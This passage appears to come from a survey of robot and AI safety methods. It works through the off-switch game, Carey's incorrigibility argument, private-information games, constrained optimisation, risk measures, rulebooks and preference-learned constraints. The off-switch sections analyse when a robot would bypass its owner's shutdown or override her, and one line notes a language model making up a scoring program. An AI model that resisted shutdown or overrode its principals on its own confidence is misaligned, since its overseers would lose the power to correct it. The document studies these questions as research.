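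The robot then samples possible weights from its belief and plans for the worst of them. Suppose nine of ten samples give the laptop no weight and one gives it a cost weight of 2.5. The direct path still has a lower average cost than the detour, but its worst cost is 3.3, compared with 1.3 for the detour. The robot therefore goes round the laptop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated map with a target, grass and dirt. The designer knew about these three but forgot that there might be lava, which covered 5 per cent of the test maps. Robots that took the written objective literally often drove into the lava, while robots using inverse reward design did so much less often. The method also helped when the robot had no feature for lava and only received 50 numerical measurements of each square. The task was much harder for all methods when the robot first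 sorted each square into one of the three known types, since it could mistake lava for the target.

A robot this cautious avoids everything its designer did not foresee, including good surprises such as a pot of gold. Worst-case planning is also sensitive to where each feature's zero is set, which is usually arbitrary, so the method has to measure rewards against a reference point. The method works only if the robot's hypothesis space contains something close to the true objective.

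A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate objective for each environment and combines them as separate pieces of evidence about what the designer wants. A designer could write one objective for an empty table and another for a desk with a laptop, which is easier than writing one that works for both.

### The off-switch game

Pressing an off switch is another action that carries information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that could prevent its owner from switching it off. Most fixed objectives give the robot a reason to do so, since it can't achieve them while it is off. In the game, the robot is considering an action, and only its owner knows the action's value to her, $U$. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by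 announcing the action and letting her decide.

Suppose the coffee arm is considering the direct path over the laptop. The owner is in a hurry, so the path is worth $+10$ to her if the laptop is scrap, which has a probability of 0.6. If she still needs the laptop, the path is worth $-10$. Acting at once has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If the arm defers and the owner judges perfectly, she allows the path when it is good and stops the arm when it is bad, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The arm gains 4 by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the person's decision gives the robot information about what she wants.

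Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1 - e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only while $e$ is below 0.4. If she errs more often, the arm's best policy is to bypass the switch. Under the noisily rational model with a difference of 10 between right and wrong, an error rate of 0.4 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.04, so the arm defers to anyone with a higher $\beta$.

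Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, the advantage of deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction})$$

The derivative measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's true value. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the person chooses well, and less when its best guess strongly favors one choice and it expects the person to overrule it.

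A robot should not always defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also allows for such exceptions, since it forbids an agent from trying to prevent a shutdown request only in circumstances the designer specifies. In those circumstances, the agent may still encourage a request, for example if its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

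### When the incentive disappears

As a robot learns, it has less to gain from deferring to its owner. If the arm assigns probability $p \geq 1/2$ to the path being good, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and deferring is worth $10p - 10e$. Deferring is better only if $e < 1 - p$, which means the owner's error rate must be lower than the probability the arm assigns to the path being bad.

| Probability that the path is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Arm defers if the owner's error rate is below |
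|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | $6 - 10e$ | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | $8 - 10e$ | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | $9.5 - 10e$ | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | $9.9 - 10e$ | 1% |

A robot that is completely certain of the objective has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether this is desirable or a flaw. One could argue that it is desirable, since a robot that really knows better would only lose value by obeying a wrong order. This argument depends on the robot's confidence being justified, which the owner can't check from the robot's own probabilities.

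A designer might try to preserve the incentive by making the robot permanently uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their game the robot can learn only from the person's decision. With other sources of information, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

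Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the incentive fails when something in the robot's design is wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 or $-50$ to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 or 54. By that calculation, stopping is never better, so the robot treats an order to shut down as noise. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which lowers the robot's average value by 2.5. The other 95 per cent add at most 1.9 to the average, so the person would be better off without the robot.

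Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem. Suppose the true probability that the short path is good is 0.6, but the arm starts with an estimate of 0.99, and its owner errs 5 per cent of the time. Deferring is really worth 5.5, but the arm calculates 9.4 for deferring and 9.8 for acting. It therefore acts without deferring to her, which is really worth only 2. The theorem about rational people doesn't help, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct.

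Some defenders of assistance games have proposed that the robot check its own model. It would obey the person for a while, test whether its model predicts her orders, and keep obeying her if it doesn't. This resembles the test for misspecification that Bajcsy and her colleagues developed. Carey replies that the check can also be faulty. If a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, it may think it has predicted every order correctly and then carry out the bad action.

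Carey's own remedy is a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that overrides everything else. In the sign-error example, hard-coding obedience to shutdown orders restores a positive expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the states in which the button works, it has an incentive to do so. Carey tries rewarding the robot for shutting down but leaves the problem unsolved. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut down needlessly, and a reward that only offsets what the robot gives up by shutting down fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit.

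### Private information

Perfect judgement and a correct prior are still not enough if the robot knows something that the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a robot helps someone delete files. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the robot knows whether the deletion code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

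| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always defers, the person learns nothing about the code. Her best policy is to allow the code to run on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average value of $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, the average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, the best the pair can achieve. The robot sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person who shares its payoff because this raises the average payoff for both.

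Garber and colleagues prove that a robot loses nothing by always deferring if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always defers when the person knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the robot runs one kind of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33. A limited ability to send messages can also reduce deference.

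A robot that could tell the person everything relevant would not need to bypass her. The coffee arm might need only a sentence, such as "the cup is full", but a system that has read thousands of documents could need more time than the person has. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a robot in an assistance game shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

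### Solving larger games

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only with about ten or fewer possible objectives. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than $10^{400}$. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

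A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues separated predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. Their neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search uses these estimates to compare possible sequences of actions. With a simulated person, the trained assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

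They also tested models of the person, using recordings of five people. A model trained to approximate the noisily rational formula predicted real actions very poorly and built much faster than people do. The best overall model combined imitation of the recordings with planning. This result casts doubt on other methods that rely on noisy rationality, although people may fit the formula better when choosing between two paths for a cup than when building a house.

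In a user study, players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The assistant learned from corrections. For example, when a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed others.

The study shows that such games can be tractable with a vast number of goals, but it measured helpfulness, not safety. Placing a wrong block loses one point and is easy to undo, unlike spilling coffee into a laptop. Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the approach to language models, with chat messages as the actions and the user's task as the hidden objective. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to make bad work look good, because its score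 would depend on how well it did the task rather than on the user's approval.

### An incentive with no limit on harm

In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, Hadfield-Menell says his research usually defines safety by comparison with having no robot. At a minimum, a wrongly specified objective should never lead to a worse result than having no robot. Optimal play in the off-switch game meets this standard only on average, and only if the robot's beliefs are correct. If the owner errs half the time, the arm bypasses her. This has an expected value of 2, which is better than having no arm, but four times in ten the arm carries coffee over a laptop she still needs.

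Deference does not limit the harm either. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, the arm defers, and the chance of a bad crossing is $0.4 \times 0.1$, or 4 per cent. That risk may be far too high if the laptop holds the only copy of a thesis.

As long as its assumptions held, a safety filter would rule out that crossing, no matter how likely the arm estimated it was that its owner wouldn't mind. The arm could still use the assistance game to decide when to ask her and to predict which of the remaining paths she would like.

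## Optimising preferences under constraints and risk limits

A robot that tries to please its owner but must also avoid certain outcomes needs a way to combine these goals. The simplest way is a weighted penalty, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If the coffee arm loses $K$ points for ruining a laptop, the designer has to make $K$ larger than any possible gain.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, calculate how large that is. If a trip has $L$ steps and no step can gain or lose more than $r_{\max}$ points, the worst safe trip scores $-L\,r_{\max}$ and the best unsafe trip scores at most $L\,r_{\max} - K$. Every safe trip therefore beats every unsafe one if

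$$K > 2L\,r_{\max}$$

For a trip of 100 steps, each worth at most one point, the penalty $K$ must exceed 200. A trip ten times as long needs a penalty ten times as large, so a penalty that worked on a small table may be too small in a large kitchen.

This settles comparisons between completed trips, but a robot has to choose before it knows how a trip will end. With $K = 201$, an extra 1 per cent chance of ruining the laptop lowers the expected score by about 2 points, so the robot would accept that risk for a gain of 3 points. Raising $K$ increases the gain needed to justify a given risk, but it doesn't stop the robot from trading risk for points. It can also make the arm useless. If $K$ is a million, a risk of one in 10,000 lowers the expected score by 100 points, the most a trip can score.

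### A budget for cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the harm separate from the reward. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state and a reward $r$ for each step. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ for each step and a budget $d$ for the total. The robot looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(x_t, u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t, u_t)\Big] \le d$$

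where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, describe this as the typical formulation of safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while respecting safety constraints.

A common way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a price per unit of cost. Writing $J^R$ for the expected reward and $J^C$ for the expected cost, the algorithm looks for a policy that maximises $J^R - \lambda J^C$ and then adjusts the price:

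$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J^C - d)\}$$

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast.

Suppose the coffee arm may spend an average of at most 0.2 seconds per trip above the laptop. The detour is again half a metre longer than the direct path and avoids one second above the laptop, so the arm takes the direct path as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.5. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\eta$ is 0.1, each crossing raises $\lambda$ by 0.08, and it passes 0.5 after seven trips. Each detour then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.02 until it falls below 0.5 and the arm takes the direct path again. The arm settles into one crossing every five trips, which averages exactly the 0.2 seconds allowed.

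The multiplier $\lambda$ penalises time above the laptop, as the weight $w$ does, but the algorithm sets it to fit the budget. If someone clutters the table and the detour grows to four metres, $\lambda$ rises to about 3.2 and the arm still crosses on only one trip in five, whereas with a fixed weight of 2.5 it would cross every time.

The arm also crossed the laptop seven times in a row before the penalty reached the right level. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that guarantees from such methods typically concern expected cost and may still permit violations during learning. Training in simulation can avoid those early crossings on the real table, but the budget still allows a crossing on one trip in five afterwards.

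### Costs that an average hides

A limit on average cost also does not restrict how the cost is distributed across runs. Suppose cost measures damage and the limit is an average of 1 per run. An arm that does damage of 100 in 1 per cent of runs, and none in the rest, meets the limit. So does an arm that scratches the table for damage of 1 on every run. But the mean damage in the worst 5 per cent of runs is 20 for the first arm and 1 for the second.

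Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, look for risk measures that fall between the average cost and the worst case. A risk measure turns a random cost $Z$ into a single number, $\rho(Z)$. In their example, a passenger would probably not be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average, but a car whose goal was never to crash would never drive.

One option is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold:

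$$P(Z > z_0) \le \varepsilon$$

With a threshold of 10 and a limit of 1 per cent, the arm that does damage of 100 meets the constraint. It would still do so if the damage were 10,000, because the amount by which damage exceeds the threshold doesn't affect the result. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but not for harms that vary in severity.

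Two other measures come from finance. The value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}$$

The conditional value at risk averages the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_s(Z)\, ds$$

The table applies the measures to three arms.

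| Damage | Average | Probability of more than 10 | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every run | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 in 1% of runs | 1 | 1% | 0 | 20 |
| 10,000 in 1% of runs | 100 | 1% | 0 | 2,000 |

The arm that scratches the table is the most dangerous of the three when measured by value at risk. Only conditional value at risk distinguishes all three and orders them sensibly. It equals the average at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so a designer can choose how cautious to be by setting $\alpha$.

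It can also be read as an allowance for errors in the robot's probability estimates. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it equals the highest average damage that could result if each outcome's true probability were up to 20 times the robot's estimate. A 1 per cent chance of damage of 100 becomes a 20 per cent chance, which again gives an average of 20.

Limiting this measure to 5 would rule out the arm that does damage of 100 in 1 per cent of runs. Such a limit gives rare disasters more weight but can still allow them. If the arm did that damage in only 0.1 per cent of runs, the measure would be 2, and the arm would pass.

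### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone propose conditions that any sensible measure should meet. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit, $\rho(Z)$, before an owner may use a robot, to cover the damage it might do. Their starting axiom is that costs are in money. Six more follow:

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $Z \le Z'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$ | A robot that never costs more needs no larger deposit |
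| Translation invariance | $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$ | A certain extra cost adds exactly that amount |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(bZ) = b\,\rho(Z)$ for $b \ge 0$ | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$ | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | Equality in the row above if $Z$ and $Z'$ rise and fall together | Robots that always fail together earn no discount |
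| Law invariance | $\rho(Z) = \rho(Z')$ if $Z$ and $Z'$ have the same distribution | Only the costs and their probabilities matter |

Some natural risk measures fail these conditions. For example, a designer might add the standard deviation of the damage to its average, to penalise unpredictability. An arm that always did damage of 100 would then score 100. An arm that did damage of 100 in 90 per cent of runs and none in the rest would have an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, so it would score 120. The second arm is rated as riskier although it never does more damage than the first, which violates monotonicity.

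Value at risk is not subadditive, meaning that the figure for two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate figures. Suppose two robot arms each have an independent 4 per cent chance of ruining a laptop worth 100. At the 5 per cent level, each arm has a value at risk of zero, so neither needs a deposit. But the chance that at least one laptop is ruined is 7.84 per cent, so the pair needs a deposit of 100. Under conditional value at risk, each arm needs 80 and the pair needs about 103, which is less than the sum of 160. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets guidelines for banks, replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk for assessing market risk.

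The average and the worst case both satisfy all the axioms, so the axioms rule out inconsistent measures but don't determine how cautious to be. They also depend heavily on costs being in money. A deposit can replace a laptop, but not the only copy of a thesis or a child's eyesight. Positive homogeneity is questionable too, since an owner who could easily pay for a broken cup might go bankrupt over damage a thousand times as large. That owner could reasonably want more than a thousand times the protection. Since only the total cost counts, the measure also does not distinguish an arm that always endangers the same guest from one that spreads the same damage over many people.

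### Strict priorities

Some designers rank the rules instead of weighting violations against each other. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer. A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rule against harming people, for example, could measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them.

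An outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. When the designer has ranked all the rules from top to bottom, the car compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves to the next only if they tie.

A car following a rulebook can still choose when every available outcome breaks some rule, because it takes the one that ranks best. A rulebook could therefore settle the conflict between the sleeping baby and the person with low blood sugar if someone were willing to rank their needs.

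In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can't stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. In another example, the car can avoid the obstacle only by swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook gives avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

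The designer can leave some priorities open. In another example, a rule against getting stuck ranks first, staying in lane and keeping a distance from obstacles rank below it with no order between them, and path length ranks last. The car must not stay blocked, but the rulebook doesn't settle whether it should pass close to the obstacle or leave its lane. A regulator could publish such a rulebook and let each country or company complete it by adding priorities, merging rules of equal rank or putting new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference in the original rulebook.

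For the coffee arm, a designer might rank injuries first, time above the laptop second and path length third. The arm would then take the detour whether it was 1.3 metres long or 400, because no improvement on a lower-ranked objective can justify a worse result on a higher-ranked one.

The same property means that strict priorities can sacrifice a lot under a lower rule for a tiny gain under a higher one. The arm would also add ten minutes to a delivery to spend a hundredth of a second less above the laptop. A robot that ranked keeping 30 centimetres from the furniture above punctuality would deliver insulin late to avoid coming one centimetre too close. In the fault example, the ranking could make a car accept a severe crash caused by someone else rather than a slight scrape for which it was to blame. Since exact ties are rare when rules measure time or distance, rules near the bottom may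 hardly ever affect the choice.

Designers can soften a strict ranking of rules by counting only violations above a threshold. If the arm treats any path that spends less than a tenth of a second above the laptop as compliant, many paths tie and the arm chooses among them by length. Designers can also give two rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum, which reintroduces trade-offs between those two rules only.

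The definition is also hard to apply under uncertainty, because it ranks outcomes and a robot must choose between actions that could each have several outcomes. If the arm compared actions by their expected violations, the smallest difference in the chance of an injury would override everything else, and the arm might never pick up the cup. A designer could treat any risk of injury below one in a million as zero, but this amounts to putting a chance constraint at the top of the rulebook.

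### Learning the constraints from people

All these methods need someone to supply the cost function or the rules. An alternative is to infer them from demonstrations. If the arm knows that its owner wants a short path, but she guides it along the detour, it can infer that there is some reason to avoid the direct path. Lin and Brown point out that this approach assumes the robot knows the task reward behind the demonstrations.

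A demonstration, like a push, can't show whether the owner has a preference or a need. If she chose perfectly, the detour shows only that her weight on time above the laptop is more than 0.5. A four-metre detour would only raise that lower bound to 3.2.

A second approach is to ask people to judge reward and safety separately. Safe RLHF, a method developed for language models, learns a reward function from some labels and a cost function from others. The coffee arm's owner would say which of two trips she prefers and, separately, which is more dangerous. This lets her prefer a fast trip and still mark it as unsafe. However, it doubles the number of questions and depends on her keeping the two judgements separate. She might call a noisy trip dangerous because she finds it unpleasant.

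### When a correct ranking gives the wrong cost

Li and colleagues found a problem with the way such methods usually turn comparisons into costs. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisily rational model for a choice between two options. If $\hat{C}(\tau)$ is the learned cost of a trajectory $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{C}(\tau_1) - \hat{C}(\tau_2)}}$$

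The model learns which trajectories are worse, but not reliably how much worse. Suppose 99 trips do no damage and one does damage of 100, for an average of 1. A model that scored the harmless trips 0 and the harmful one 5 would predict people's choices between them with 99.3 per cent probability, so further training would do little to raise the 5. The average score would be 0.05. If the limit on average damage were 0.5, the robot would be judged safe even though its true average was twice the limit.

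Li and colleagues argue that safety costs often have heavy tails because one failure leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a hazardous position for the next few moments, and its costs keep adding up.

Their remedy uses a second kind of label, in which people also mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe. The learned cost should be at most zero for safe trajectories and positive for unsafe ones. For an unsafe trajectory, the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the label, is

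$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{C}(\tau) - \delta)}}$$

The constant $\delta$ creates a "dead zone" above the threshold, and training pushes unsafe trajectories out of it. For a trajectory with a learned cost of 1, the loss pushes the cost up with a strength of 0.27 when $\delta = 0$ and 0.5 when $\delta = 1$. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the distribution of learned costs a heavier right tail. They don't prove that the tail has the right weight, and in their tests $\delta = 2$ made it too heavy and the robot too cautious.

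The full method first trains the cost model on existing labels. It then trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier while collecting small batches of new labels. It also uses these new labels to adjust $\delta$, so that the model predicts violations about as often as people report them. Another loss term rewards variation in the learned costs, to give the policy a clearer signal.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, using five random seeds for each. The table gives the average return (total reward) and the true cost for the three navigation tasks, in which a robot must reach targets or push objects while avoiding obstacles.

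| Source of the cost function | Goal (budget 20) | Push (budget 35) | Button (budget 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost known | 23.5 return, 20.7 cost | 4.8 return, 36.2 cost | 9.0 return, 38.3 cost |
| Li and colleagues' method | 23.4 return, 18.5 cost | 3.2 return, 34.9 cost | 8.7 return, 37.5 cost |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 24.3 return, 27.0 cost | 4.1 return, 41.9 cost | 9.0 return, 50.8 cost |
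| RLSF, which learns a yes-or-no cost | 5.8 return, 8.2 cost | 1.1 return, 20.1 cost | −2.0 return, 4.3 cost |

The method's average cost stayed within the budget on all six tasks, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model exceeded it on five. The sixth task, a two-legged walker, had a light enough tail or a loose enough budget that the ordinary model also stayed within budget, and it earned a higher return than the method. On Push, staying within the budget lost the robot a third of the return it could earn when it knew the true cost.

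Without fresh labels for the cost model to learn from, the average cost on Goal rose from 18.5 to 22.7, above the budget. In two simulated driving tasks with a budget of 0.1, the full method's costs were 0.07 and 0.08. In a preliminary test with a small language model, the method won 82.1 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, against 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF, with another AI model as the judge.

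Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes human feedback is free of noise and inconsistency. This assumption matters most when the method uses labels to calibrate the model. If people overlook half of the unsafe runs, perhaps because carrying coffee over a closed laptop looks harmless, the method will tend to adjust $\delta$ until the model misses a similar share. Even with perfect labels, the method would limit only the average cost, so the robot could still do damage of 100 in 1 per cent of runs.

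### Crowds with different goals

Safe or unsafe labels are not always available. Lin and Brown study comparisons from a crowd whose members want different things and have not said which of their choices were about safety. They assume that each person's reward has two parts:

$$r(x, u, z) = r_{\text{user}}(x, u, z) + r_{\text{share}}(x, u)$$

The variable $z$ stands for the person's own goals, which the robot can't observe. The shared part is $-K$ for unsafe actions and zero otherwise. If $K$ exceeds the bound given earlier, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and a single reward function learned from unlimited data will also rank them that way.

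The robot could add this learned reward to the reward for a new task, but the learned reward also reflects crowd preferences that have nothing to do with safety. If most people in the data like their coffee on the left of the laptop, for example, the learned reward would bias a robot arm towards the left even when its new owner wants the coffee on the right.

Lin and Brown prove that the learned ranking exactly matches one group's ranking if that group supplies a large enough share of the data. This share is smaller when the group ranks the trajectories that people disagree about further apart. With 100 trajectories, the share is 99 per cent if the group ranks any disputed pair next to each other, and 66 per cent if it ranks at least 50 others between every disputed pair.

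Lin and Brown propose combining behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network sorts the comparisons by the goals that seem to lie behind them, and the robot learns a separate behaviour, or skill, for each goal. A second policy then switches between these skills to maximise reward on the new task. If every skill avoids unsafe actions, the combination should too. Lin and Brown prove this for perfectly learned skills and show that the possible number of violations grows as the skills get worse.

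The experiments tested two versions, Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL, in six simulated environments with three random seeds. In the table, a reward of 1 is what a robot earned when it knew the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 is what a robot incurred when it ignored safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety penalty known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
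| Comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Learned reward added to task reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Combined skills, Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Combining skills removed nearly all the violations. Adding rewards did too, but it reduced performance more and was very sensitive to the weights. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the results for combined skills changed by less than 0.02 on average, while adding rewards did worse by at least 0.1. But in a task called Reach, Safe-VPL had a cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for adding rewards. Comparisons about safety alone gave the best results of any learned method, which suggests that designers should still collect separate labels if they can.

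Lin and Brown generated the preferences from known reward functions rather than collecting them from a real crowd. The method assumes that the preferences accurately reflect a consensus about safety. To test this assumption, they flipped some labels at random. Violations increased as they flipped more labels, but the task reward hardly changed. A developer who monitored only task reward would therefore get no warning that the training data had become unreliable.

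Random mistakes are also easier to handle than shared ones. If nobody in the crowd knows that a certain cleaning spray damages screens, more comparisons won't reveal it. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, observe that work on safe robot learning often overlooks the possibility that people give incorrect safety signals, and that robots may have to balance the differing values of several people. The crowd model lets people have different goals but assumes they agree on what is safe.

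### Choosing among verified controllers

Preferences can do less damage if they only select among behaviours that engineers have already verified. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) is such a system for a robot arm. A user might ask it to hand over a screwdriver with the handle pointing towards them. A language model turns the request into a sequence of steps, a short program that scores how well each movement fits the request, and the settings of a safety controller.

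The language model picks one of three existing controllers rather than writing its own, and all three are provably safe under the ISO standards for contact with people. One stops the arm before any contact could occur, another slows it near people so that they can touch it, and the third keeps contact forces low. The model also picks from preset groups of speed and stiffness limits for different situations and levels of experience. If it gets the user's preference wrong, the arm may move too fast for their taste or approach from the wrong side, but the chosen controller's limits still apply.

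Within those limits, the planner multiplies the estimated probability that a movement will succeed by the estimated probability that the user will like it. A weighted sum can let a high probability of one make up for a low probability of the other. Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and a 10 per cent chance of pleasing the user, while another has chances of 50 and 45 per cent. With equal weights, the first plan has the higher sum, 1.0 to 0.95, but the second has the higher product, 0.225 to 0.09. The product still trades success against preference, so the safety guarantee has to come from the controller.

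Eighteen people, 16 of them with experience in robotics, tried the screwdriver task with a real arm. Of the participants, 83 per cent agreed that the system took their preferences into account, and 94 per cent preferred it to a planner that only tried to complete the task. When participants gave their own instructions, 67 per cent liked the result better than the standard version. Half chose the intermediate speed settings, half chose the expert ones, and nobody chose the beginner settings. This may reflect the participants' experience in robotics, and people using such an arm at home might choose differently.

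In simulated tests on 15 tasks, the system also matched hidden preference scores significantly better than the task-only planner and a planner that used a sum, and its success rate was about the same or higher. It had trouble with vague requests, such as placing an object "as far left" as possible. When a request was unlike the examples in its prompt, the language model tended to make up a scoring program instead of reporting that it had none. A query took 29 seconds on average, so the system could not respond to an objection raised while the robot was already moving a cup over a laptop.

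The verification also covers only what the controllers measure. They limit contact with people, so an arm could obey all three while carrying coffee over a keyboard. The choice of controller can affect safety too. The one that allows contact may suit an adult reaching for a screwdriver but not someone who panics when a machine comes near. A designer could let the language model choose freely among the controllers for most users but restrict its choice for such a person.

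Most of the learning methods described here have no verified layer underneath. Kim and colleagues conclude that training on preferences can make a policy less likely to act unsafely, but does not rule out unsafe actions by construction or give formal assurance. Suppose such training cuts the share of trips on which the coffee arm crosses the laptop from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. At ten trips a day, the arm would still cross the laptop three or four times a year.

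## Safety filters for hazards learned from images and language

A safety filter could add firmer protection beneath learned preferences, but only against failures that an engineer can describe in terms of the robot's state. Whether coffee spills depends on how the liquid is sloshing, which depends on how full the cup is and how the arm has moved over the last second or two. No simple equation in positions and velocities captures when coffee will spill, a bag will tear, or a stack of plates will topple. Without a state that describes the hazard, the reachability calculation can't be done.

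Most people can tell from a photograph whether coffee has spilled. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such judgments to train a latent safety filter. The filter learns what failure looks like from labelled camera images, and which actions lead to it from recordings of a robot.

### From camera images to a safety value

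The method starts with a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows from an action. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the camera images and joint readings $o_t$ into a list of numbers, the latent state $z_t$. A transition model $p$ then predicts the next latent state from the present one and the robot's action $u_t$:

$$z_t \sim \mathcal{E}(z_t \mid \hat{z}_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} \sim p(\hat{z}_{t+1} \mid z_t, u_t)$$

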